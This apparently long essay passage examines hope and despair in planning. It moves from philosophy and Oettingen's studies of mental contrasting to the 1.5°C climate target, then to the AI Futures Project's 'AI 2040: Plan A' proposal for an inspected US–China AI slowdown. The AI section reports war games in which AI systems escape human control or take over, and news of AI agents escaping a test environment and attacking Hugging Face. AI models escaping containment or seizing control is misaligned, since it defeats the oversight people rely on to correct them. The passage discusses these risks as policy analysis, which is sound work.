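In *Hope*, Bovens (2021) adds that hoping involves spending time imagining what the outcome would be like. He thinks many of hope's benefits come from this imagining, which keeps people going and leads them to look for ways of reaching the outcome. It may also show them that they want something slightly different. A journalist who daydreams about a Pulitzer Prize may realise that she mainly wants recognition, which she can get in other ways.

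Bovens also argues that hope helps people accept good gambles. The economist Paul Samuelson once offered his colleagues a coin toss that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One of them refused a single toss but said he would take a hundred. Bovens thinks that anyone who can afford to lose $100 should accept the single toss too, and that people refuse because they dwell on the loss. Hope turns their attention to the gain, while fear helps people refuse bad gambles. But people need to work out whether a gamble is good before they can tell whether they need more hope or more fear.

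### Despair about the climate

In *Climate Change* (2014), the political theorist Catriona McKinnon responds to people who accept that warming is serious but do nothing because they think their own emissions make no difference. She uses an example from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. A victim is wired to a machine with a thousand switches, and each switch seems to add too little current for him to notice. He feels nothing when all the switches are off and agony when all are on, so at least one switch must make a difference he can feel. By the same reasoning, some individual emissions must have made climate change worse, and anyone's next one could do the same.

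McKinnon deliberately concludes only that a person could make a difference. This refutes someone who thinks it impossible. But McKinnon also counts as despair the judgement that success is extremely unlikely, and her argument does not refute that judgement. Someone who thinks there is a one in a billion chance that their flight matters can accept everything she says about the switches. They would still need to know how much harm the flight would do if it did matter, which is a question about expected value.

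McKinnon then explains that despair is harmful because it can be self-fulfilling. A climber at the edge of a crevasse who has committed to crossing has a better chance of clearing it if she believes she can. The example works because she has already decided to cross. If she could still walk round, she would want an accurate estimate of the gap before she built up her confidence.

McKinnon accepts that people are often better off giving up an impossible or bad aim. Menges and Altehenger (2025), in *The Value of Climate Despair*, go further and defend despair about the harm itself. They imagine a woman on Kiritimati, a Pacific atoll, who expects rising water to drive her from her home. Despair lets her grasp how bad this is in a way that a neutral belief would not. It may also give her a pause to rethink her aims, and it shows other people that she cares. Menges and Altehenger do not claim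 that she ought to despair. Anh-Quân Nguyen's *In Defence of Despair about Climate Breakdown* also disputes McKinnon's view that despair is irrational while people can still make a difference.

Gloomy forecasts can be as wrong as hopeful ones. McKinnon's article opens with a warning from *Nature* that the Arctic's summer sea ice could be gone as early as 2015. In 2025, several million square kilometres of it still survived the summer. Someone who gave up in 2014 because of that warning would have done so on bad evidence.

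### When hope becomes self-deception

Pettit argues that hope does not require self-deception, because a hopeful person can admit that she is acting on an assumption she does not believe. He even allows her to decline to hear all the evidence, as a patient might ask her friends not to quote survival rates. That seems fair when she alone bears the consequences, but a minister who refuses to hear that a dam may fail is putting other people's lives at risk.

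Bovens is more worried that hope will affect belief, for two reasons. People who picture an outcome in detail may confuse what they imagined with what they learned. And because hoping does improve a person's chance of jumping a creek, people wrongly conclude that it also helps where it has no effect, such as with the weather for a picnic.

The planning team could guard against this by writing down its 5% estimate before it starts drawing streets, and asking an outsider to make a fresh estimate a year later. If the team's own figure has climbed to 30% and nothing has changed in the council, the drawings are the likely cause.

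A hope can also be unreasonable when nobody is deceived. Moellendorf claims in *Hope and Reasons* that people can reasonably hope only for what is "sufficiently possible". How possible an outcome has to be is debatable, and may depend on what the hope leads someone to do. Hoping for a cure does a patient very little harm if she keeps taking her medicine, but a great deal if she stops.

### Positive fantasies and positive expectations

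The psychologist Gabriele Oettingen has spent decades studying whether picturing success helps people achieve it. In *The Motivating Function of Thinking About the Future*, Oettingen and Mayer (2002) distinguished expectations (judgements of how likely an outcome is) from fantasies (images of it). They asked 83 male students in Munich how likely they were to find a suitable job, and how often they had positive and negative daydreams about starting work. Two years later they reached 40 of them. Students with higher expectations had received more job offers and earned more. Those whose daydreams were more positive had received fewer offers, earned less and sent out fewer applications.

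Three further studies followed students in love, students facing an exam and patients recovering from hip replacements. In each, expectations predicted success, while positive fantasies predicted less success. Oettingen and Mayer suggest that a pleasant fantasy lets people enjoy success in advance and makes them overlook the work it will take.

The job study has limits. It lost more than half its students, and in a sample of 40, a measured correlation of 0.3 could reflect a true one anywhere from about zero to 0.6. It also scored fantasies by subtracting the frequency of negative daydreams from that of positive ones, so a student could get a low score by worrying a lot, and perhaps the worry led him to send more applications. Because the study did not assign students their daydreams, it cannot show that the daydreams caused the differences in outcomes.

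In other studies, experimenters told participants what to imagine. Kappes and Oettingen (2011) describe one in which people who pictured perfect dart throws scored lower than people who pictured missing and correcting their aim. In another, people who imagined having done very well at anagrams then solved fewer than people who imagined having failed, but only if nobody had asked them how well they expected to do. According to Oettingen and Mayer, when participants stated an expectation first, those who imagined success did better. Picturing success may do less harm to people who have already made a forecast.

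Oettingen and Reininger (2016) say that fantasies reduce effort at least when the goal is hard to reach. Almost every reform a possibilist works on is hard to achieve.

### Contrasting the wish with the obstacle

Oettingen's remedy is mental contrasting, in which people picture the outcome they want and then the main obstacle in the present. Oettingen, Hyeon-ju Pak and Karin Schnetter tested it in four experiments for *Self-regulation of goal setting* (2001). People who contrasted became strongly committed to a goal if they expected to succeed and weakly committed if they did not. People who only fantasised, or only thought about the present, stayed moderately committed whatever they expected. In *Turning Fantasies About Positive and Negative Futures into Self-Improvement Goals* (2005), Oettingen, Mayer and colleagues found a similar link between expectations and commitment when people contrasted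 a future they feared with what was good about the present.

Later experiments measured performance as well as commitment. Krott and Oettingen (2018) asked people to contrast fantasies about how things might have gone with reality. Those people went on to write better get-well letters and job applications, and to solve more reasoning puzzles, than people who only fantasized or thought about something irrelevant.

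The average benefit of mental contrasting is modest. Cross and Sheffield's 2019 meta-analysis on health habits found an effect of 0.28 standard deviations within four weeks, which means about 61% of people who used mental contrasting would do better than the average person who did not. A 2021 meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues covered 21 studies that combined mental contrasting with plans of the form "if this happens, I will do that", and found an effect of 0.34.

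A recent replication casts doubt on the theory that mental contrasting, or comparing a goal with the obstacles to it, discourages people who expect to fail. FORRT's *Mental contrasting instigates goal pursuit by linking obstacles of reality*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, describes a 2026 attempt by Milyavskaya and colleagues to repeat a 2012 experiment. Among people with low expectations, they found no significant difference between contrasting and an irrelevant exercise (p = 0.34). This leaves open whether contrasting helps people who expect to succeed, but possibilists usually have low expectations. If the original theory is right, a team pursuing a reform with a 5% chance of success should lose enthusiasm after honestly contrasting it with the obstacles, even when the gain is large enough to justify the work. The exercise may have little effect on the team's enthusiasm if the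 replication is right.

### From personal goals to public policy

In all these experiments, the person who daydreams also has to do the work. In politics, one group writes the proposal, another votes on it and a third pays for it. A planner's fantasy might reduce her own effort, or it might win the support of a mayor who works harder than she did. Experiments on job applications can't show which effect is more common.

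In 2014, Timur Sevincer and colleagues found that the more positively an American newspaper's economic pages described the future during the financial crisis, the more the stock market fell over the following weeks. They also reported that more positive presidential inaugural addresses preceded worse economic results. But presidents have given only about twenty inaugural addresses since 1933, and they may choose cheerful words because they expect trouble.

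Sevincer (2019) describes research in which students who pictured academic success made less effective plans than students who pictured the detailed steps towards it. An artist's impression of a street full of cafés is like picturing success. Backcasting is more like picturing the steps, because a team works back from the goal and soon finds what is missing, such as a depot. Councils may respond to these two methods as the students did, but nobody seems to have tested this.

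### The 1.5°C target

Climate policy provides the clearest large test of possibilist research. At the Paris conference in December 2015, governments agreed to hold warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to "pursue efforts" to limit it to 1.5°C. Small island states had campaigned for the lower figure for years because rising seas threatened their survival. Lenzi points out in *Hope, Pessimism, and the Shape of a Just Climate Future* that the agreement legally obliges states only to submit pledges and report on their progress.

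The conference also invited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, to report by 2018 on the effects of 1.5°C of warming and on emission pathways that would limit warming to that level. In its previous assessment, in 2014, the IPCC had noted that only a limited number of studies explored such pathways. Governments requested the report after choosing a goal that many experts thought was out of reach.

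By October 2018 the IPCC could draw on 90 pathways that kept warming below 1.5°C or brought it back below that level by 2100. In the pathways where warming passed 1.5°C only slightly or not at all, carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 45% between 2010 and 2030 and reached net zero around 2050.

All the pathways with little or no overshoot also relied on taking between 100 billion and 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide out of the air over the century. One way is to plant forests. Another is to grow crops, burn them for energy and bury the carbon dioxide from the chimney. In one of the IPCC's four illustrative pathways, people used so much less energy that forests and other land could remove all the carbon dioxide required. In another, which overshot by more, power plants and factories buried about 1,190 billion tonnes from burnt crops, equal to some 28 years of today's emissions.

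The IPCC considered physical, ecological, technological, economic, social and institutional conditions, and concluded that there was no single answer to whether limiting warming to 1.5°C was feasible.

### Whether the world could have done it

Jessica Jewell and Aleh Cherp, who study energy transitions, argued in 2020 that a pathway in a computer model shows only that the modelled economy could follow it. To judge political feasibility, researchers must also ask who would act, when, and whether those actors could bear the costs. Researchers can look for evidence in what countries have managed before.

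In 2021, Cherp, Jewell and colleagues compared the past growth of wind and solar power with the growth required in 1.5°C scenarios. In countries where growth had already peaked, onshore wind had typically added at most 0.8% of the national electricity supply in a year, and solar 0.6%. Half of the scenarios required the whole world to exceed 1.3% for wind and 1.4% for solar. In 2024, according to the energy research group Ember, solar generation grew by 474 terawatt-hours, or about 1.5% of the world's electricity, while wind grew by only about 0.6%. Precedent was a fair guide to wind, but a forecaster who relied on it in 2021 to rule out global solar growth above 1.4% would have been wrong within three years.

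Carbon capture has done much worse. In 2024 Tsimafei Kazlou, Cherp and Jewell compared the pathways with existing plans for capture plants, the failure rate of earlier plans, and the past growth of other technologies. Only about 10% of the pathways stayed within the limits these suggested, and nearly all of those involved burying less than 600 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2100.

Christoph Bertram and colleagues (2024) used several models to estimate the world's remaining chance of keeping peak warming below 1.6°C. With the most ambitious policies the models allowed, the chance was about 50%. When they assumed that many governments lack the capacity to enforce such policies, the best chance fell to between 5% and 45%, depending on the model and the assumptions.

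Researchers at the University of Hamburg asked what people were likely to do. Their *Hamburg Climate Futures Outlook* calls a future plausible if the evidence gives it an appreciable probability, a stricter standard than Voros's. The 2021 edition judged it implausible that the world would fully decarbonise by 2050. The 2023 edition examined ten social forces, including lawsuits, protests, regulation and corporate behaviour. It found that none was strong enough to bring about deep decarbonisation by 2050, and that corporate behaviour and consumption were working against it. It also found that limiting warming to 1.5°C was not plausible. This does not contradict the IPCC, which had asked what would have to happen, not what was likely to.

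Since then the target has become harder to meet. The World Meteorological Organization estimated warming in 2024 at about 1.55°C, making it the first calendar year above 1.5°C, although the target refers to an average over decades. In June 2025 Piers Forster and colleagues, who update the IPCC's main indicators each year, estimated that for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, people could emit only another 130 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the start of 2025, or about three years of emissions at the current rate.

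The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025*, published that November, projected warming of 2.3 to 2.5°C this century if governments keep all their pledges, and 2.8°C under current policies. It also projected that the long-term average would pass 1.5°C, very probably within a decade. In the report's best remaining scenario, warming would exceed the 1.5°C target by about 0.3°C and return to it by 2100.

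On the IPCC's central estimate, reversing each 0.1°C of warming means removing about 220 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, so reversing 0.3°C would take about 660 billion. That is more than the total amount buried in almost any pathway within Kazlou's limits, although forests and lower methane emissions could also reverse some of the warming. The evidence now weakly supports the hope of returning to 1.5°C after exceeding it, but not the hope of staying below it.

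In a book reviewed in La Vie des idées (2022), Moellendorf argued that hope of avoiding 1.5°C of warming was possible and morally required, because people can see the causes of the danger and preventing it costs less than suffering it. That target is no longer reachable, but his reasoning still supports cutting emissions quickly, because 1.7°C would do less damage than 2.5°C.

### What the research changed

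Defenders and critics both tend to credit the 1.5°C research with large effects. Some of these effects are easy to trace, but the evidence for others is little more than their timing.

| Development | Connection to the 1.5°C research | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dozens of new pathways by 2018 | Governments asked for the report, and modellers produced pathways for it | Strong |
| Britain's net-zero law of June 2019 | Ministers asked their advisers to reconsider the old target a week after the report appeared | Strong, though protests added pressure |
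| The Glasgow climate pact of 2021 | Governments repeated the 45% cut and the mid-century date | Strong for the wording, unknown for emissions |
| School strikes for the climate | Greta Thunberg began hers in August 2018, two months before the report | The report did not start them, but it gave them figures to quote |
| Lower projections of warming since 2015 | Policies tightened, while solar, wind and batteries became cheaper | Nobody has isolated the effect of the 1.5°C research |

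Britain is the best documented case. The old law required emissions to fall 80% from 1990 levels by 2050. In October 2018 ministers asked the government's advisory committee for new advice, which they probably would not have done without the report. The committee recommended net zero in May 2019, and parliament changed the law the following month. The change did not itself cut emissions, but it altered what ministers had to plan for.

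The target has also acquired legal weight. In a July 2025 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice treated 1.5°C as the primary temperature goal that the parties to the Paris Agreement had accepted. Lawyers can now use the figure, which was an aspiration when small island states won its inclusion in 2015, even though warming is now passing it.

The fall in projected warming matters far more and is much harder to explain. At the time of the Paris conference, projections ran from about 3 to 3.5°C. The UN Environment Programme attributes 0.1°C of the latest year's improvement to a change in method, and expects the American withdrawal from the Paris agreement to cancel another 0.1°C. Governments might have adopted much the same policies under a 2°C target, because cheap solar panels appealed to them whatever the target. Annual greenhouse gas emissions still rose by 2.3% in 2024, to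 57.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

Broader claims for hopeful visions have less support. Cork, Alexandra and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Alternative Futures in the Anthropocene*, review seven decades of work on alternative futures and report that it has helped people from different backgrounds reach a shared understanding of problems and pathways. That may be valuable, but it is still several steps from passing a law. Skoglund (2023), in *Existential Hope and Existential Risk*, suggests that attractive visions could draw more people into work on the long-term future. The essay also lists worries that such visions might attract careless people or encourage overconfidence, and it presents all these points as personal opinion open to discussion.

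### Whether hopeful pathways delay action

Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters made the best-known version of this charge in *The Trouble with Negative Emissions* (2016), calling reliance on future carbon removal "an unjust and high-stakes gamble". The gamble tempts governments because it appears to give them more time. At the present rate of about 42 billion tonnes a year, the remaining carbon budget of 130 billion tonnes would run out in about three years. If a pathway assumes that somebody will later remove 400 billion tonnes, the budget for the same target appears to last more than twelve. If the removal never happens, the extra emissions cause about 0.18°C of warming, which affects people who had no part in the decision.

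Giulia Realmonte and colleagues (2019) modelled a more extreme case, in which governments plan on machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air but then cannot build them at scale. They found that warming could exceed the target by up to 0.8°C. The modelling does not show whether any government has actually slowed its emissions cuts because it expected to have these machines.

Duncan McLaren and Nils Markusson (2020) describe five periods of climate policy since the early 1990s. In each, governments framed the goal differently and modellers introduced new technologies to meet it, including carbon capture at power stations and later the burial of carbon from burnt crops. Few of these technologies were deployed at the promised scale. This pattern fits the charge that promising future technologies delays emissions cuts. It also fits a simpler explanation, that governments delayed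 because cuts were expensive and unpopular, and cited whatever technology was in fashion.

Experiments on the public give mixed results. Victoria Campbell-Arvai and colleagues (2017) told 984 American adults about carbon removal. Some descriptions made people see climate change as less threatening, which indirectly reduced their support for cutting emissions. Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding (2016) found that good news about progress on emissions also weakened people's motivation to act. But when Christine Merk and colleagues (2016) told German participants about cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, the participants bought no fewer carbon offsets than people who had not heard of it.

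The largest study of climate messages suggests that tone makes little difference. Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tested eleven short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The best one raised support for climate policy by 2.6 percentage points. A frightening message increased information sharing the most, but it reduced the effort people put into a task that funded tree planting.

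Press disputes about climate optimism rarely mention such results. The New Republic quotes a critic who calls media optimism a "cruel fantasy" because the political will for deep cuts is missing. La Vie des idées' *Climate Hope* repeats the opposite concern, that despair may help bring about what people dread. Optimism and despair can both be used to justify delay. William Lamb and colleagues (2020) catalogued arguments for putting off climate policy, including faith in future technology and the claim that it is already too late.

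The bus game suggests why some hopes are more dangerous than others. A company that expects other countries to buy solar panels has a reason to build a larger factory, which makes panels cheaper and leads more countries to buy them. Carbon removal in 2070 is more like the neighbour's flood wall, because a government that expects it has less reason to cut emissions now. The charge of delay is therefore plausible for pathways that depend on large future removals and weak for those that depend on early building. Nobody has shown how much delay the pathways that depend on removals have caused.

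McLaren and others have proposed separate targets for cutting emissions and for removing carbon, so that promising one cannot excuse failing at the other. The European Union's climate law partly does this by setting a limit of 225 million tonnes on how much carbon uptake by forests and land can count towards its 2030 target.

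## Planning for good outcomes with advanced AI

Many developers of advanced AI are in the same position as the bus operator and the council. They might slow down if their rivals did, but they expect their rivals to race. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published on 9 July 2026, describes how the United States and China could slow down together. Its authors are Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo, according to *ai 2040 plan a thread*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. The project's previous scenario, *AI 2027*, was a forecast that ended either in human extinction or with a few people holding power permanently. *AI 2040: Plan A* instead sets out what its authors think governments should do.

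### A slowdown that each side can check

The main fear behind the scenario is an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and build their own successors faster than people can check them. The scenario assumes this would produce superintelligence in 2030 if nobody intervened. AI dominates the American election of 2028, and the next president proposes a deal to China. In 2029 both countries stop training new systems for about six months while they set up inspections. Training then resumes under a limit on capability that the two governments raise together.

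They stop again in the mid-2030s, when AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts. They put huge numbers of these systems to work on alignment, which means making AI systems reliably do what people intend. They allow superintelligence only once they think they have solved alignment, in 2040.

Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the change should take "maybe a decade or so" rather than a single year, which is still very fast. In the scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans have jobs. Governments pay everyone else an income from the proceeds. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the project, told Semafor that he and his colleagues are "not exactly de-growthers".

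The deal has to work between governments that don't trust each other. Advanced AI needs enormous numbers of specialised chips, and most of these sit in data centres too large to hide. The proposal estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Each country would open its data centres to the other, and companies would publish how they train their systems. If the deal broke down, each side could disable the other's new data centres. Both countries would accept inspection at the same time, which avoids the dispute over who goes first that helped to defeat the Baruch Plan.

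### How the authors wrote it, and why

The scenario's writers worked forwards year by year, asking at each step what the people involved would do next. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, describes the rules in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The writers stipulate that the American government makes only good choices, while every other government follows its own interests and tries to thwart the United States when that serves those interests.

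Kokotajlo explained in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that, apart from the main recommendations, everything in the story is a prediction of what would follow from them. For example, Americans in the scenario receive a larger income from AI than foreigners. The authors expect this but would prefer equal payments in the long run. He conceded that they should have distinguished their predictions from their wishes more clearly, since a reader can easily confuse the two.

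The scenario depends on some large assumptions. One concerns timing, and Kokotajlo thinks there is an even chance that AI systems will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028. Another is that people can solve alignment given enough time. He doubts that human researchers could do it in a decade, but thinks a billion fast and honest AI researchers might do it in a few years. If they failed, the two governments could extend the pause.

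Alexander's favourite reason for publishing Plan A is that it sets a minimum standard for other proposals. When a politician proposes a retraining scheme or a ban on data centres, voters can ask where it would lead and whether the result would be as good as Plan A. He also invokes Friedman's argument that people with a plan ready have the advantage in a crisis. Kokotajlo expects governments to muddle through regardless of what anyone writes, but thinks they will do it better if people have worked through the possibilities beforehand.

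Within three weeks of the plan's publication, Kokotajlo said he wished the scenario had begun with domestic regulation in the United States, followed by an offer to China. He had changed his mind mostly because of comments from readers, who would have had less to correct in a vaguer proposal.

### What the authors' odds mean

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the authors' estimates of the chance of Plan A, "or something like it", ranged from about 5% to 20%. He put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments carried the plan out, and added that different people would give different answers. Together these figures give the chance that the plan happens and the world avoids catastrophe:

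0.05 × 0.85 ≈ 4% at the low end, and 0.20 × 0.85 = 17% at the high end.

All of these are guesses. Lawfare mentions that Kokotajlo soon altered his own estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan.

The remaining 83 to 96% is not the chance of catastrophe, because things might go well under some other policy or by luck. Nor do the figures measure what the authors' work was worth, which depends on how much the scenario changes the odds. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 50% without a deal and 15% with one, and that publication raises the chance of a deal by a tenth of a percentage point. The work then lowers the chance of catastrophe by

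0.001 × (0.50 − 0.15) = 0.00035,

or about one in 2,900. That would be an extraordinary return on a year's work by a small team. If the scenario instead persuaded some officials to wait for a grand bargain when they could have passed a modest law, the effect might be negative. Nobody has measured the tenth of a point, and it could well be zero.

### Whether American leaders would be so wise

The stipulation about the American government matters because it takes for granted the cooperation there was most reason to doubt. When asked which side is less likely to want a deal, Kokotajlo said probably the United States, because it is ahead and may see no need for one.

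Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders currently believe time is on their side and don't take the danger of losing control of AI very seriously. They might want a deal if they began to fear that danger or realised they were not going to catch up.

A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubts that politicians would connect AI with China, since most of them see the two as separate issues. If the public became angry enough, the reader thinks, a president might take over the AI companies, which is easier to explain to voters than a treaty. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion, someone else suspected that much of the scenario was too "out there" to persuade policymakers. The team shared that worry to some extent and, according to Alexander, moved the material on dividing up the galaxies to an epilogue so as not to put off readers in Washington.

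Kokotajlo's main reply is that governments can change their minds very fast. He points out that the Trump administration opposed all AI regulation, then ordered a halt to the deployment of one of Anthropic's Claude models for fear that users could get around its safeguards. He also cites the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, which seemed impossible until Hitler invaded the Soviet Union.

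He also cites about 100 war games the project has run, in which participants play governments, companies and AI systems. The players representing the United States and China often agreed to shut AI down, but usually too late, after a system had escaped human control. About ten of the games began with the two governments already interested in something like Plan A, and those went much better on average.

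The games are weak evidence because the organisers chose the starting point and one player decided whether the AI systems were aligned, so the results largely reflect what the participants already believed. The ten games suggest that a deal would help once leaders wanted one, but they can't show how likely leaders are to want one.

A government that changes its policy quickly can also reverse it. In one game, the two countries restricted computing power for several years but learned little about alignment. A new American administration then lifted the restrictions, and misaligned AI systems took over. An actual deal lasting from 2029 to 2040 would have to survive at least two presidential elections.

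Kokotajlo is now sympathetic to the AI writer Richard Ngo's argument that domestic issues may drive each country's AI policy more than rivalry does. He suggests that the United States could start by requiring AI companies to spend 80% of their computing power on customers and 20% on research, which may now take about half. He guesses that this requirement would slow progress by 25 to 50%, and he thinks it would slow China too, because Chinese companies copy so much from American ones. Congress could pass such a law without a treaty. Critics of possibilism who favour small steps might approve, although the change would be large for the companies.

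### Whether the plan concentrates power

Under Plan A, officials in Washington and Beijing would decide which AI systems are safe enough to build. Luisa Rodriguez, interviewing Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours, suggested that a president who wanted to become a dictator could abuse that authority.

Kokotajlo answered that the plan creates no global regulator, since each country would regulate its own companies. He thinks the greatest danger is an army of superintelligent systems under one person's command, with nothing comparable to check it. A company six months ahead might gain such an army during an intelligence explosion, but a six-month lead would matter much less if progress were slower. If companies had to publish their training methods, outsiders could also look for hidden loyalties, such as instructions to obey the president in a constitutional crisis.

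This is a good argument for preferring Plan A to an unrestricted race. It is less reassuring when Plan A is compared with the present, because Kokotajlo admits that power might end up more concentrated than it is now. Published training records protect people only if courts, voters or officials can act on what they find, and he agrees that transparency would not be enough to stop a determined president. In one of the war games, the players solved alignment, but the American president still became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

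Some readers object to the ending for a related reason. In the scenario, once governments trust their AI systems, they give the systems control of matters such as nuclear weapons, so that the systems would refuse a human leader's order for an unprovoked launch. Elected leaders keep control of ordinary policy. A country that did this could not easily reverse the decision.

### If the deal breaks down

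Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how fast AI might progress, thinks that if the plan collapsed, the result could be more dangerous than the race the plan had replaced. Countries would keep building data centres throughout the slowdown. If they started racing again in 2033, they would have far more computing power than in 2029, and might make as much progress in a month as they would earlier have made in a year.

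That is why the proposal would let each side disable the other's new data centres. But the other side would presumably retaliate, so a country that used this power would wreck much of its own economy. Suppose this economic loss is 10, and a rival's forbidden project has some chance of causing a loss of 100. The country gains by acting only if that chance is above 10%. If AI later becomes so important that the economic loss rises to 30, the country will tolerate any project with less than a 30% chance of disaster. The threat therefore becomes less credible as the economy comes to depend on AI.

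Kokotajlo accepts much of this. He wants the step to require a large sacrifice, so that nobody takes it over a tariff dispute, and he expects countries to tolerate some projects that frighten their neighbours. Davidson would rather stop construction of new data centres and let companies keep improving their methods. Kokotajlo calls that a very reasonable alternative, but he favours his own version because a country can destroy a data centre but not undo the invention of a method. Extra computing power would also make it practical to use safer but less efficient designs.

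Under either arrangement, regulators could still approve a dangerous system because they believe it is safe, which is the failure that worries the authors most.

### Too much restraint or too little

The plan is poorly suited to a world of slow AI progress. A reader at Astral Codex Ten complains that if AI will only produce some useful inventions, slowing it down would delay them for no reason. Alexander had already conceded that in such a world "I'm wrong about everything". The rules against an intelligence explosion would be less of a burden if no explosion was coming, and Kokotajlo estimates that the first inspection equipment would cost less than $10 billion. But the six-month halt and the later limits on capability would still hold back ordinary products.

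Other critics think the plan restrains research too little. In the discussion below the AI Futures Project's launch post, one commenter argues that somebody will probably discover a method efficient enough to run superintelligence on modest hardware, and that inspecting giant data centres would then achieve nothing. The commenter would make it a crime to share advanced AI research with anyone who lacks a security clearance, whereas the plan would require companies to publish their research.

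One reply in the discussion was that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether an AI system is safe. Another was that if American and Chinese officials were constantly present in each other's laboratories, as the commenter proposed, both governments would learn of the efficient method, and either could then use it in secret. The commenter answered that any delay is worth having because it gives people more time to find a way out.

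The authors also take seriously what they call Plan S, shutting down the development of advanced AI altogether. They prefer Plan A mainly because they expect any agreement to fail eventually. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the last of them expired in 2026. If a total ban collapsed after ten years, the world might have made little progress on alignment. People who think governments could keep an agreement for 50 years have good reason to prefer Plan S, and Kokotajlo says he might switch if he came to believe that.

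### Plans for different amounts of political will

Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had earlier published *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). He asked what people should do at different levels of political will, and ordered his plans from the most will to the least. His Plan A is also an international agreement to slow down for about ten years, but it is a separate, much shorter text. The letters have a slightly different meaning in *AI 2040*, where they stand for choices open to an American president.

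| Letter | Greenblatt's plans: what people in power will support | *AI 2040*: what the president does |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments want a strong agreement, which allows roughly ten years for safety work | Agrees with China on a slowdown that both can check |
| B | The American government makes a longer lead over rivals a top priority, which allows one to three years | Slows down a little and tries to hold Chinese AI back, perhaps by sabotage |
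| C | The leading company will spend its lead of two to nine months on safety | Regulates modestly, so as to stay ahead of China |
| D | The leading company is not very concerned, but 10 to 30 of its staff are, and they control about 3% of its computing power | Lets the companies race |

Researchers can't choose how much political will there is, but they can use Greenblatt's plans to prepare for different levels of it. Greenblatt considered an international agreement unlikely and the situation in Plan D the most likely of the four. A researcher who followed the rule for dividing effort across scenarios might therefore spend most of her time on what 20 people inside a company could do, and some on inspections.

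She might also try to raise political will instead of waiting for it. Some work is useful under several plans. For example, a device that reveals what a data centre is doing would help with a treaty and could also help one government enforce its own law.

### Playing to your outs

In card games, an "out" is a card still in the deck that would turn a losing hand into a winning one. A player who can win only by drawing the queen of hearts should play as if she will draw it, because her choices matter only if she does. The commenter on the launch post who wanted tighter controls on research used "playing to our outs" to mean preparing for unlikely cases in which people get lucky. A sudden surge of political will could be one such case.

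Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warned against basing plans on convenient assumptions in *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy* (2022). He argued that people who allow themselves one such assumption tend to add another when the next difficulty appears, and that after several they are planning for a world that has almost no chance of existing.

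Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance of a deal between the United States and China. She could design inspections that would be worth 100 under any deal and nothing otherwise, so the work has an expected value of 10. She then thinks of a better design that works only if both governments give inspectors complete access. If there is a 30% chance of that once they have made a deal, the whole chance is

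0.10 × 0.30 = 3%,

and the better design must be worth more than 333 to beat the first one. In general, an extra assumption with probability q has to make the work more than 1/q times as valuable. The right figure for q is the probability given the assumptions already made. Governments serious enough to sign might be unusually willing to open their doors, and if the chance of access was really 60%, the better design would need to be worth only 167.

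The card player knows which cards are left, but the researcher may be wrong about which events would lead to a good outcome. If she acts as if the event she hopes for were certain, she can also make her position worse in every case where it doesn't happen. A company would make this mistake if it dropped its own safeguards because it expected a treaty in 2029.

Some of the assumptions in *AI 2040* are fairly safe, such as the need for large data centres in the next few years. Others are much less safe, especially that the president will be wise and that the deal will outlast her. The authors also wrote short accounts of how Plan A might fail, including through a hidden project or mistaken regulators, which help readers remember how many things have to go right.

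### Events since publication

In July 2026, news broke that OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Later that month, Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that this was worse misbehaviour than he had expected by 2026. But he thought government was doing better than he had expected, because the Trump administration had proved willing to confront AI companies.

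In September the heads of some leading AI companies began to call for a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for outside evaluators inside companies, coordination between companies on pace, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match that commitment. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to the Indian outlet ETV Bharat.

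On 25 September, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the American government announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue on superintelligence. The next exchange was due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary, legally non-binding accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press reported that Trump also vowed never to "stifle" AI.

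These events make a deal somewhat easier to imagine. A president in 2029 could propose inspections more quickly to officials who had already been meeting for three years. But the September announcements did not commit either country to slow down or to open a data centre to inspectors, and Trump said he did not want to slow down. The companies' statements are a better sign of willingness, although each company still has reason to wait for the others before giving up much.

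None of this is evidence that *AI 2040* influenced anybody. Amodei and the two governments had the Hugging Face attack and other incidents to react to, and the scenario's publication two months earlier may be a coincidence.

### How good a future would be if people survived

Suppose everything in Plan A worked and nobody lost control of AI. People could still go on to build a mediocre world. The Scottish philosopher William MacAskill takes up this problem in *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays from the research organisation Forethought. He divides the expected value of the future into two factors:

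value = chance of survival × quality of the future if people survive.

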